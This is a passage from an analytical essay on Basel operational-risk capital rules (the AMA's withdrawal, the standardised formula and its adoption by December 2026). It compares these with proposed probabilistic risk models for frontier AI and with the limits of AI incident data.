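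The Committee could have kept the AMA under the same floor, much as Credit Suisse wanted. But the floor applies to the total across all risks, so it would have been a weak check on operational risk alone. If the standardised methods gave €80 billion for credit risk and €20 billion for operational risk, and the bank's credit models gave €65 billion, its AMA model could produce a figure as low as €7.5 billion, less than 40% of the standardised one, before the floor took effect. A separate floor for operational risk would have prevented this. But the Committee would still have had to design the standard formula, and banks and supervisors would have had to keep maintaining complex models whose main effect on minimum capital would be a limited discount.

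### Principle, cost and politics

The strongest argument in principle against the AMA is that nobody could check a bank's 99.9% estimate, and the bank gained if the estimate was too low. Either problem alone might have been manageable. Supervisors can accept uncertain estimates from someone with no stake in the result, and they can accept estimates from an interested party if later events soon expose mistakes. The lack of comparability was also an objection in principle, because banks with the same risk are supposed to hold the same minimum capital.

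These arguments justify no longer letting banks estimate the extreme tail. But regulators could have met both objections without replacing the models with a formula, by requiring a common model and setting its tail themselves. Cost and politics probably mattered more in the choice between that model and the formula.

A common model would have needed specialists at every bank and supervisor to apply it and keep it consistent between countries. A formula takes much less work to check. But withdrawal may have saved less work than the Committee hoped. Credit Suisse expected large banks to go on modelling operational risk for stress tests and Pillar 2, and predicted that their models would become even more diverse without common rules. Years later, Risk.net's *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA* reported that risk managers still saw good reasons to keep investing in them.

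The politics are harder to document. Coen said there was broad agreement about the AMA, but Risk.net's *Op risk capital fight a limp political thriller* says the Committee's members were split roughly evenly. The article reports that French and German regulators favoured the AMA, while an unnamed source at one regulator said the Americans were very keen to remove models. US banks complained that the AMA gave national regulators too much freedom and left US banks with far higher capital requirements than their European competitors. Federal Reserve economists, including Migueis, worked on the first version of the formula, and an industry study found that it would raise capital requirements much more at European banks than at US ones. The article relies partly on anonymous sources, and the Committee declined to comment.

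Negotiators then changed the formula to reduce the increase. Evan Sekeris of the consulting firm Oliver Wyman told Risk.net that they were adjusting the coefficients to reach totals they already had in mind. A formula suits such bargaining because each country can calculate what a change in a coefficient would cost its banks. With a common model, countries would have found the cost much harder to calculate, because it would also have depended on future scenarios, control factors and supervisors' decisions.

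## Has the standardised approach worked better than the models?

The formula from these negotiations is much easier to check than the AMA and gives steadier figures for a bank with few large losses. But it measures risk only crudely, and nobody yet knows whether it protects banks better. The European Union has applied it only since January 2025, the UK plans to start in January 2027, and the rules for the largest US banks still include the AMA.

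### The final formula

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* sets out the calculation (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets). It starts with a business indicator, which stands in for the scale of the bank's activities. The indicator adds up three items from the bank's accounts, each averaged over three years:

- income from interest, leases and dividends
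- income from services, such as fees for payments or advice
- gains or losses on trading and other financial positions, with a loss counted as a positive amount

A trading loss of €1 billion therefore raises the indicator as much as a profit of €1 billion. Under Basel II's simpler methods, a bank that lost money on trading needed less capital for operational risk, even if it traded just as much.

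The rates rise with size, like income tax brackets. A bank needs 12% of the first €1 billion of its business indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above €30 billion. For an indicator of €35 billion, this gives

(1 × 12%) + (29 × 15%) + (5 × 18%) = €5.37 billion.

This amount is the business indicator component. The next step adjusts it for the bank's own history. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, after recoveries. The internal loss multiplier is then

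ln(e − 1 + (loss component / business indicator component)^0.8),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the two components are equal, the multiplier is exactly 1.

Suppose the bank has lost an average of €0.5 billion a year. Its loss component is €7.5 billion, or 1.40 times its business indicator component, so the multiplier is 1.107. The capital requirement is €5.37 billion × 1.107, or about €5.94 billion. The next table repeats the calculation for other loss histories.

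| Average yearly losses (€ billion) | Multiplier | Capital requirement (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| 0.358 | 1.00 | 5.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 5.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.38 | 7.43 |
| 2.0 | 1.74 | 9.33 |

Because of the logarithm, capital rises much more slowly than losses. Doubling a bank's losses never raises its capital requirement by more than about 26%. For banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, past losses normally don't affect the requirement. A national supervisor can also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank in its country, and the bank in the table would then need €5.37 billion whatever its past losses.

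In the running example, the standardised approach is much steadier than a fitted model. Peters and colleagues gave a bank with that loss profile a business indicator of about €14 billion. If its losses have averaged the expected €89 million a year, the final formula requires about €1.8 billion of capital. A new loss of €2 billion raises this by just over 40%, to €2.6 billion, whereas it raised the lognormal model's figure by about 70%. A €10,000 loss, which added more than €250 million to the model's figure, makes practically no difference to the formula's. However, the large loss stays in the average for ten years and then drops out all at once, even if nothing about the bank has changed that year.

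### Which criticisms still apply?

Two detailed technical critiques, by Peters and colleagues and by Mignola and colleagues, appeared in mid-2016. Both tested the Standardised Measurement Approach (SMA), an early version of the standardised approach that the Basel Committee had proposed that March. The SMA had five brackets, with rates from 11% to 29%, and multiplied average yearly losses by 7, rising to 14 for losses above €10 million and 19 for those above €100 million. The final formula has three brackets and multiplies average yearly losses by 15 whatever their size, so some of the criticisms no longer apply in the same form.

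Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose underlying risk never changed, and found that capital could more than double from one year to the next. Some of these banks were implausible. One had average losses of €769 million a year but a business indicator of only €2 billion. Capital also reached double its long-term average at a more realistic bank, with an indicator of €14.7 billion. But that takes a single loss of about €2.8 billion, which the simulation's severity curve produces about once in 2,000 years.

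Such jumps are still possible under the final formula, but they require larger losses. If the bank with an indicator of €35 billion starts with a multiplier of 1, a single loss would have to reach about €28 billion to double its requirement. If it instead had no earlier losses, a loss of €4.7 billion would double its requirement.

Mignola and colleagues found that the SMA varied more than a fitted model. Their simulation gave each bank a business indicator drawn at random from the range that a survey of 54 banks suggested for its level of losses, so much of the variation came from differences in size between banks with similar losses. This is a good reason to doubt that the formula treats equally risky banks equally, but it doesn't show that one bank's requirement would swing from year to year.

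Splitting a bank in two lowers the total capital required by less under the final standard than it would have under the SMA. In one of Peters and colleagues' examples, a bank needs €5,771 million under the SMA, but two banks half its size need €5,387 million in total, or 7% less. For a bank with an indicator of €35 billion, a split would have cut the SMA's business indicator component by 11%. It cuts the final standard's component by only 3%, from €5.37 billion to €5.19 billion. The bank would also have to become two separate groups, since a group calculates its requirement from consolidated accounts. Peters and colleagues accept that regulators might have wanted to encourage very large banks to split. Higher rates for large banks also fit the US evidence that the largest banking groups lose more per dollar of assets.

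Another of their objections concerned the rule that a bank must record related losses as one loss. Suppose a single mistake leads to 20 claims of €6 million each. As separate losses, they would have added €84 million to the SMA's loss component, but as one loss of €120 million they would have added €228 million. A bank's decision about which losses were related could therefore have changed its capital substantially. The final formula gives every loss the same weight, so it adds €180 million either way.

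Removing the extra weights on large losses made the capital requirement even less sensitive to the risk of such losses. Mignola and colleagues compared two banks with the same business indicator and the same average losses, one with only losses below €10 million and the other with only losses above €100 million. The second bank is far more exposed to a disastrous year. In their examples, the 99.9% value-at-risk of the riskiest loss profile was about 33 times that of the safest with the same average losses. Yet the second bank would need at most 1.5 times as much capital as the first under the proposed SMA, and the same amount under the final formula.

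They also calculated how much protection the SMA would provide. For a bank with a business indicator of €20 billion and typical losses, the SMA required €4.3 billion in capital. The bank's 99.9% value-at-risk ranged from €1.0 billion to €13.1 billion, depending on the severity curve, though they acknowledged that many of the cases with the heaviest tails may not resemble real banks. Across their examples, the SMA covered anything from about a once-in-100-years loss to one rarer than once in a million years.

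By this standard the formula is badly inaccurate. But Mignola and colleagues knew the true severity curve because they had chosen it, and a real bank doesn't know which curve its losses follow. The AMA tried to measure real differences in tail risk that the formula ignores, but it often couldn't.

The criticism that the formula gives no credit for better controls applies fully to the final version. Like the SMA, it uses only one of the AMA's four inputs, the bank's own losses. Mignola and colleagues imagine two similar banks that discover the same weakness. One spends heavily to fix it and the other does nothing, yet both have similar capital requirements for many years. Under the AMA, the first bank could have argued for a lower figure, although US supervisors left little room for such reductions.

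Peters and colleagues also feared that banks would record fewer losses, because each recorded loss could raise their capital requirement. The final standard partly addresses this by requiring a bank with inadequate loss data to hold capital equal to at least its full business indicator component, and by letting its supervisor impose a multiplier above 1. These rules deter only banks that expect their supervisors to notice the missing losses.

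### Do past losses predict future ones?

The case for the multiplier depends on whether a bank that has lost more than others of its size will go on doing so. Curti and Migueis, both Federal Reserve economists, tested this in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016). They used quantile regression, which estimates how large losses could be in a bad year instead of an average one. Past losses helped predict the size of these bad-year losses, and how often a bank had suffered losses was a particularly useful predictor.

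Curti and Migueis found in *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (2023) that a bank's past losses help to predict its future ones, even after controlling for a wide range of financial characteristics. Past losses therefore seem to provide information beyond the bank's size and type of business, which the business indicator already captures to some extent. Curti and Migueis suggest that loss records reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk.

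This is good evidence for taking past losses into account, even though Migueis had helped to develop the first version of the formula. It is weaker evidence for the multiplier itself. The 2016 study found the frequency of losses especially informative, but the multiplier uses average losses, which depend mostly on a few large events when the tail is heavy. Many moderate losses may mean that a bank has poor controls throughout, whereas one enormous loss may have been bad luck or had a cause the bank has since fixed. A few decades of data from US banks also don't show whether past losses predict a once-in-1,000-years loss.

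The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, decided to set the multiplier to 1. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* gives its reasons:

- The multiplier rises too slowly when past losses are very large.
- Rare, severe losses differ so much from one another that they are poor predictors of future ones.
- Old losses become less relevant as a bank's business changes, but the formula gives them full weight for ten years.

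The first reason is that the multiplier reacts too little to losses. The other two are that some of the losses it reacts to may be a poor guide to risk. The PRA therefore leaves past losses to supervisors, who can consider each bank's circumstances when they decide on additional capital under Pillar 2. This is more flexible, but it brings back some of the judgement that the Committee had removed from the minimum requirement.

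Even with the multiplier set to 1, a very large fine can still raise a bank's capital requirement, because operational losses also count as "other operating expenses" in the business indicator. Peters and colleagues objected to this double counting in the SMA, and it remains in the final standard.

### Adoption by December 2026

In March 2020 the Committee postponed the start date by a year, from January 2022 to January 2023. Several countries took longer. The table uses ORX's tracker and covers the jurisdictions that have set a date and made a final choice about past losses.

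| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do past losses affect the multiplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February or April 2023, depending on a bank's financial year | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes, but optional for smaller banks |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |

India has also chosen to count past losses, but ORX lists no start date for it.

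These choices weaken one of the main arguments for a standard formula. A bank with a business indicator of €35 billion and average losses of €1 billion a year needs €7.43 billion of capital in a country that counts losses, but €5.37 billion in one that doesn't. But this difference is much easier to understand than one between two AMA models. Banks must disclose their loss data even where the multiplier is 1, so an investor can recalculate the requirement on the same basis.

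The formula also requires less interpretation than the AMA did, though it still requires some. In March 2026, for example, the Committee clarified how banks should treat rental income from investment properties in the business indicator (A&O Shearman, *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework*, 2026). The Committee can settle such a question once for all banks, whereas under the AMA each bank could choose its own severity curve.

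The United States has taken the longest. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed a version in which past losses could raise a bank's requirement but not lower it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision with no adjustment for past losses. The agencies issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026, after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a significant backlash against the first.

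The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a new operational risk requirement that would depend on a bank's volume of business and be lower for activities with lower observed operational risk, such as investment management. The agencies' summary mentions no adjustment for a bank's own losses. The reductions bring back something like Basel II's separate rates for business lines, which makes the formula more sensitive to a bank's mix of activities but not to how well the bank runs them.

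The proposal would remove the AMA from US rules. The largest US banks now calculate their capital ratios twice, once with a standardised method and once with the "advanced approaches", which include the AMA. The stricter result applies (Holland & Knight, 2026). Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) describes how a single standardised calculation would replace both.

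Smaller banks, including most with assets between $100 billion and $700 billion, could choose whether to join the new system. *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* (Clancy, 2026) points out that some foreign banks' US operations could therefore avoid the new requirement.

The rules were still not final in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to approve them by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Banks may need longer to apply them, and the March proposal gave no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

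### Models outside the minimum requirement

Many banks still model operational losses for their own assessments under Pillar 2, using scenarios or a loss distribution model. In the UK, the PRA combines a bank's past losses, its forecasts and its scenarios with supervisors' judgement.

Mignola and colleagues point out that in most countries the formula's minimum works as a floor, so a bank with low risk has little reason to pay for an elaborate model. Suppose the formula requires €5.37 billion. If the bank's own model gives €3 billion, the bank must still hold €5.37 billion. If the model gives €7 billion, the supervisor may demand up to €1.63 billion more. A bank with high risk therefore has a reason to produce a figure just below the floor. The conflict of interest that affected the AMA remains, but an underestimate can at worst leave the bank holding only the standard minimum.

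Stress tests use models to answer a narrower question. The Federal Reserve specifies a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose over nine quarters, including its operational losses. It doesn't have to estimate the probability of the recession or the size of a once-in-1,000-years loss. The results affect how much capital the largest US banks need, so the same operational losses can count in both the stress test and the formula. The Federal Reserve says the agencies looked for overlaps between requirements when preparing the 2026 proposals and tried to reduce those overlaps where appropriate.

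Managers can also use loss models to decide which controls are worth buying. If a type of payment failure costs a bank €20 million and happens once every two years, a backup system that halves its frequency would save an average of €5 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that a year. The bank can base this estimate on its records of past failures and check later records to see whether the system worked. Such models can still be biased. If a bank uses one to divide its capital among its business units, each unit benefits from a low estimate of its own risk.

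## What do the probabilistic risk models proposed for frontier AI calculate?

The most detailed risk model proposed for frontier AI estimates how much harm one kind of event, such as a ransomware attack, causes in an average year, first without AI and then with it. Like the loss distribution approach (LDA), it combines how often harm occurs with how large it is, but it also breaks each event into steps that AI could make easier, in an attempt to explain the frequency.

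AI companies mostly don't use probabilistic models to calculate risk. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, so a company adds safeguards if tests show that its system can do something dangerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a test measures only a source of risk. It doesn't show how large the risk is or whether the safeguards reduce it enough.

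### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published its alternative in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the cybersecurity report applies it to nine types of attack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom of around $100,000.

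The modeller starts by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Existing lists of each would give 560 combinations. SaferAI's team chose nine by asking which were common and realistic, and where AI was likely to help. The nine range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

The modeller then splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The modeller estimates the probability of success by breaking the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and gaining administrator rights, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. A step belongs in the model only if failing at it would make the attack fail. Some steps offer a choice of routes. If an attacker can try two independent ways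 into a network, one with a 30% chance of working and the other with a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%.

The team next estimated a baseline value for every factor, assuming that attackers make little or no use of AI. It based these estimates on incident reports, law enforcement figures and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. In the ransomware scenario, the best guesses were a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious code and a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights.

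Adding AI to the model requires a measure of what an AI system can do, so the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the tasks in each from easiest to hardest.

Experts then estimate the uplift, which is how much AI increases the likelihood, number or harm of attacks. Given the hardest task that an AI system can reliably solve, they estimate how likely a group with full access to the system is to succeed at a particular step. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a best guess and a range each time. Their answers link benchmark scores to each factor in the model. When a new AI system appears, the modeller can test it on the benchmark and look up the matching estimates without consulting the experts again. Nine cybersecurity experts made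 the estimates for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate several experts.

The last step combines all the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

### A worked example

At its core, the calculation is a product:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

The figures in the next table are invented.

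| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Harm per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly harm | $500 million | $1,296 million | 2.6 |

Multiplying the chances of three steps gives the probability of success. Without AI, a group has a 40% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then taking control of the network, and a 50% chance of then stealing and encrypting the data, so its overall chance of success is 10%. AI raises the first chance to 50% and the second to 60% but leaves the third unchanged, which raises the overall chance to 15%. The modeller can multiply these figures because each is the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps have succeeded.

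No factor rises by more than half, but the expected harm is 2.6 times as large. A capability test of a single step could easily miss this increase. Murray and colleagues also calculate each factor's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the ratios. In this example, the higher probability of success accounts for 43% of the increase, and each of the other factors for 19%.

Like the nine models, the example assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the probability of getting that access. If safeguards left only a quarter of the groups with access, the extra harm would fall from $796 million to $199 million. The models also leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response.

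So far each factor has had a single value, but the experts give ranges. Suppose that, with AI, each factor is independently and equally likely to take a low or a high value: 200 or 280 groups, 50 or 70 attempts per group, a 10% or 20% chance of success, and $400,000 or $800,000 of harm per success. Expected yearly harm then ranges from $400 million to $3.1 billion across 16 equally likely combinations, and its average is still $1,296 million. It exceeds $1 billion in ten of the 16, so the modeller would report a 63% probability that expected yearly harm is above $1 billion.

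The real simulation does the same with continuous ranges. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many rounds, the results form a distribution of expected yearly harm that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

### An uncertain average is not a bad year

The 63% in this example is the probability, given what the experts believe, that the *average* yearly cost of attacks is above $1 billion. Murray and colleagues state that all the randomness in their simulation comes from uncertainty about the factors, and none from good or bad luck in a particular year, so the 63% is not the probability that next year's attacks will cost more than $1 billion. Their summary says the method can give the probability that annual damage exceeds a certain amount, but the simulation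 gives only the probability that average annual damage exceeds it.

The difference may be small for thousands of similar attacks a year, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, but it is very large for rare events. Suppose experts agree that an attack costing $10 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected yearly harm is $100 million, and because the experts are certain of both numbers, the simulation returns $100 million every time. An LDA model of the same event would simulate some years with no loss and others with a $10 billion loss, and its 99.9% value-at-risk would be $10 billion.

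The next table compares the two models part by part.

| Part of the model | LDA | SaferAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One bank's losses in one cell | Worldwide harm from one scenario |
| Frequency | Number of losses per year, estimated from records | Attackers × attempts × probability of success |
| Severity | A curve fitted to individual losses | The average harm per success, with a range |
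| Main evidence | The bank's own and other banks' losses, with scenarios | Past incidents for the baseline, expert estimates for the effect of AI |
| One round of simulation | The total loss in one imagined year | The expected yearly harm under one set of estimates |
| Combining the parts | Adds up the cells, or links them with a copula | Keeps the nine scenarios separate |
| Main output | 99.9% value-at-risk | A distribution of expected yearly harm, compared with the baseline |

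Murray and colleagues mention an extension that would bring the models closer together. A two-level simulation would first draw a set of estimates and then simulate individual years under each set. This would give the chance of a very bad year, but the modeller would need a severity curve for individual attacks, including the largest ones. A later section discusses whether anyone could estimate that curve.

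The other major difference is how the models treat frequency. An LDA model counts only losses. If a bank has ten frauds a year, the model doesn't include how many people tried or what stopped the others. The AI model includes both, so a modeller can use it to estimate the effect of a change. In the worked example, a defence that halved the chance of taking control of the network would cut expected harm from $1,296 million to $648 million. The modeller can also estimate what would happen if AI systems learned to solve harder tasks, which no record of past attacks would show.

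The AMA's control factors were meant to do something similar, but few banks let them affect capital directly. SaferAI's team makes the causal part central, but it has to rely on experts to estimate how a benchmark score relates to a criminal's chance of success, because nobody has measured that relationship.

### What the nine models found

The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One matched the best benchmark results of October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a lot since then, so current systems are probably closer to the second level.

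At the 2025 level, expected harm exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected harm rose again at the higher level. No single factor explained the results across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the 2025 level of AI appeared to *reduce* expected harm. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did. This can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as harm per attack, the method calculates the average as

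(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $10 million, which gives an average of $3.2 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $2.2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $4 million, the average falls to $2.3 million. The model would then calculate that AI makes attacks less harmful, although the higher best guess was meant to represent greater harm.

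The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and presents them as a starting point for criticism. It considers comparisons within and between the models more useful.

### Other designs

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system instead of the attack. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a chain of failures would damage a reactor core. An assessor works through a structured list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that one feature were as strong as it plausibly could be. This includes harm the system causes by doing something well and harm it causes by failing.

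The assessor then traces a path from the feature to the harm and places its likelihood and severity in wide bands, because data on new or very rare events are too scarce for exact figures. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, summarise the formula for likelihood as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

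If an assessor puts these at 50%, 10% and 1%, the estimated likelihood is one in 2,000. With tenfold bands, the assessor would report only that it is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A report card then combines the results for all the risks assessed. Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

Using wide bands makes it possible to cover more risks in less depth, whereas SaferAI's team covered fewer risks in more depth. Wide bands also avoid a false impression of precision. A bank couldn't have used them to set its capital requirement, which has to be a definite amount of money. But an AI developer or regulator may need to know only whether a risk is above or below a threshold, and a band is enough to show this unless the threshold falls inside it.

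Bayesian networks are a way of organising such estimates. A network is a diagram in which each point is an event or quantity, and arrows show which ones affect the probabilities of others. SaferAI's models take this form, with the benchmark scores at the start of the arrows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can solve a certain task. An attack has a 15% chance of success if it can and 10% if it can't. Before any test, the estimate is

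0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%.

If a test then shows that the system can solve the task, the estimate rises to 15%, and everything that depends on it changes too. A developer could compare the updated result with a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability of a given harm. Murray and colleagues propose translating a general threshold into one for each scenario and working out how effective the safeguards must be to keep the risk below it. They describe this as a possible use and don't report anyone having made a decision this way.

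According to Murray and colleagues, a framework by Rodriguez and others measures how much AI reduces the cost of an attack's bottlenecks, the steps that take up at least 10% of the attack's resources. It draws on more than 12,000 real cases in which attackers used AI. If writing the malicious code makes up $60,000 of a $100,000 attack and AI halves that, the attack becomes 30% cheaper. The framework doesn't estimate how many more attacks would follow or how much harm they would do. SaferAI's team prefers probabilities because money, time and expertise are hard to convert into one another, though it concedes that a model based only on cost may be simpler.

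Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI has estimated how AI could change the risk of bioterrorism. He asks, for instance, how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He calculates the change in probability and damage, but starts from hypothetical test results.

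Elija Perrier, who also co-wrote the paper by Touzet and colleagues, has proposed a design mathematically closer to the LDA. It divides an AI-related event into stages, uses copulas to link the risks and, where AI data are missing, borrows "lookalike distributions" from other fields. Banks similarly filled gaps in their own records with other firms' losses, but those losses came from the same industry.

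Other researchers have proposed quantifying safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. The proposed methods assign a probability to each claim in the argument and calculate a degree of confidence in the conclusion. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 90% certain. To reach 99%, each claim would have to be about 99.9% certain.

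Touzet and colleagues think a safety case can't replace a risk model, because people writing a safety case look for enough evidence to show that a system is safe instead of mapping the ways it could cause harm. They admit that a risk model with many uncertain factors can't give an exact total with high confidence. But a wide range can still be useful, whereas a safety case that is only 90% certain may have failed at its purpose.

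### The case for putting numbers on AI risk

Touzet and colleagues, like SaferAI's other authors, argue that numbers make a risk easier to compare, criticise and manage. Supporters of these models don't claim that numbers are always more accurate than words. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give figures too much weight, especially precise-looking ones, and that every estimate depends on its assumptions.

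A regulator can compare a numerical risk estimate with a limit. US aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI capability threshold isn't tied in this way to the amount of harm society will accept.

Using numbers also helps experts find where they disagree. Two experts might both say that AI will "significantly" help ransomware groups, when one means 20% more successful attacks and the other means ten times as many. Once they state those numbers, they can work out which step of the attack they see differently. Developers and evaluators can then run further tests on the factor that contributes most to the uncertainty, and defenders can focus on the step where AI helps attackers most.

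Finally, later events can contradict a numerical estimate. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays level, something in the model is probably wrong. This argument is strong for ransomware because attacks are frequent enough for security firms to notice a large change, though they might struggle to tell whether AI caused it. The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes, as the record of Basel's 99.9% standard suggests.

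Some of these benefits require much less accuracy than others. To decide which step of an attack to defend, a company only needs to know roughly how the steps compare. A model that overstates all harm by a factor of five can still be accurate enough for that. Applying a risk threshold requires the absolute level of risk, so the same error could lead a regulator to block a system that is safe enough.

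### Finance as a precedent

AI researchers often argue for quantifying risk by pointing to other industries, mainly nuclear power. The first large probabilistic study of reactor safety appeared in 1975. The Three Mile Island accident four years later involved a combination of equipment failures and human errors that probabilistic methods were better suited to analyze than the older ones.

Touzet and colleagues also use finance as a precedent, writing that risk modelling has been shown to reduce risks there. They cite a 2007 textbook on market risk and a 2010 handbook for risk managers. They present the LDA as the way operational risks "are quantified". They do not mention that the Basel Committee decided in 2017, eight years before they wrote, to withdraw such models from the calculation of minimum capital.

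Their description isn't wrong, since many banks still use the LDA for internal assessments. But the omission matters because they propose that AI developers estimate their own risks and that regulators compare the estimates with a limit when deciding whether to allow a system's deployment. Under the AMA, regulators also relied on figures from banks' own models. Finance still offers some support for the proposal, because regulators continue to accept many banks' models of market and credit risk, where data are more plentiful. But the precedent for operational risk is that regulators replaced the models with a formula.

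Touzet and colleagues also survey the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding. For certification, the programme accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify, such as tests of the hull at a specified pressure, so it excludes probabilistic estimates. Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should also combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the most severe harms. They acknowledge that developers can't yet provide such guarantees, because engineers don't understand the inner workings of AI systems well enough to prove how the systems will behave.

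## Do AI risk models face the same data and tail problems?

AI risk models share most of the AMA's statistical problems, which are much worse for some kinds of harm than for others. In the table, "stronger" means an objection counts for more against AI risk models than it did against banks' models. "Loss of control" means that AI systems act in harmful ways and people can't stop or correct them.

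| Objection | Common cybercrime | Biological attacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Equal | Stronger | Stronger |
| Unknown tail | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger |
| Hidden dependence | Equal | Stronger | Stronger |
| Change over time | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| No way to check the result | Weaker | Equal | Stronger |

### What the incident databases contain

Entry numbers in the public AI Incident Database had reached 1,697 by September 2026. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles a larger list from news articles, which had about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts that list's recent average at more than 300 a month. The ORX consortium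 of banks had records of far more events in 2015, about 350,000 losses, and knew the cost of each.

Modellers need costs to fit a severity curve, but AI incident records rarely include them. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that uses a language model to rate each entry in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. A modeller can sort incidents with such ratings but can't fit a lognormal curve to them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures, had no data on costs either. The incidents also vary widely. A modeller estimating losses from ransomware can't use incident 1,697, in which a police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

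Many incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two stages that a harm must pass to be included. People must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must then reach somebody who reports it. If 30% of harms pass the first stage and 20% of those pass the second, the database contains only 6% of harms. A fatal self-driving car crash will almost certainly be included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be, because no single victim can afford to pursue the case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event.

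Banks' records were incomplete too, but a bank knew its own reporting threshold and could correct for the small losses below it. Nobody can make the same correction for AI incidents, because whether an incident is recorded depends on language, publicity and the victims' resources as well as its size.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists lose interest in incidents as they become routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger. The databases also don't record how often people use AI without an incident. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55% in 2025, but if use of AI doubled in the same period, incidents per use fell by 22%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting usage figures from the organisations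 that use AI, along with records of failures that somebody caught in time.

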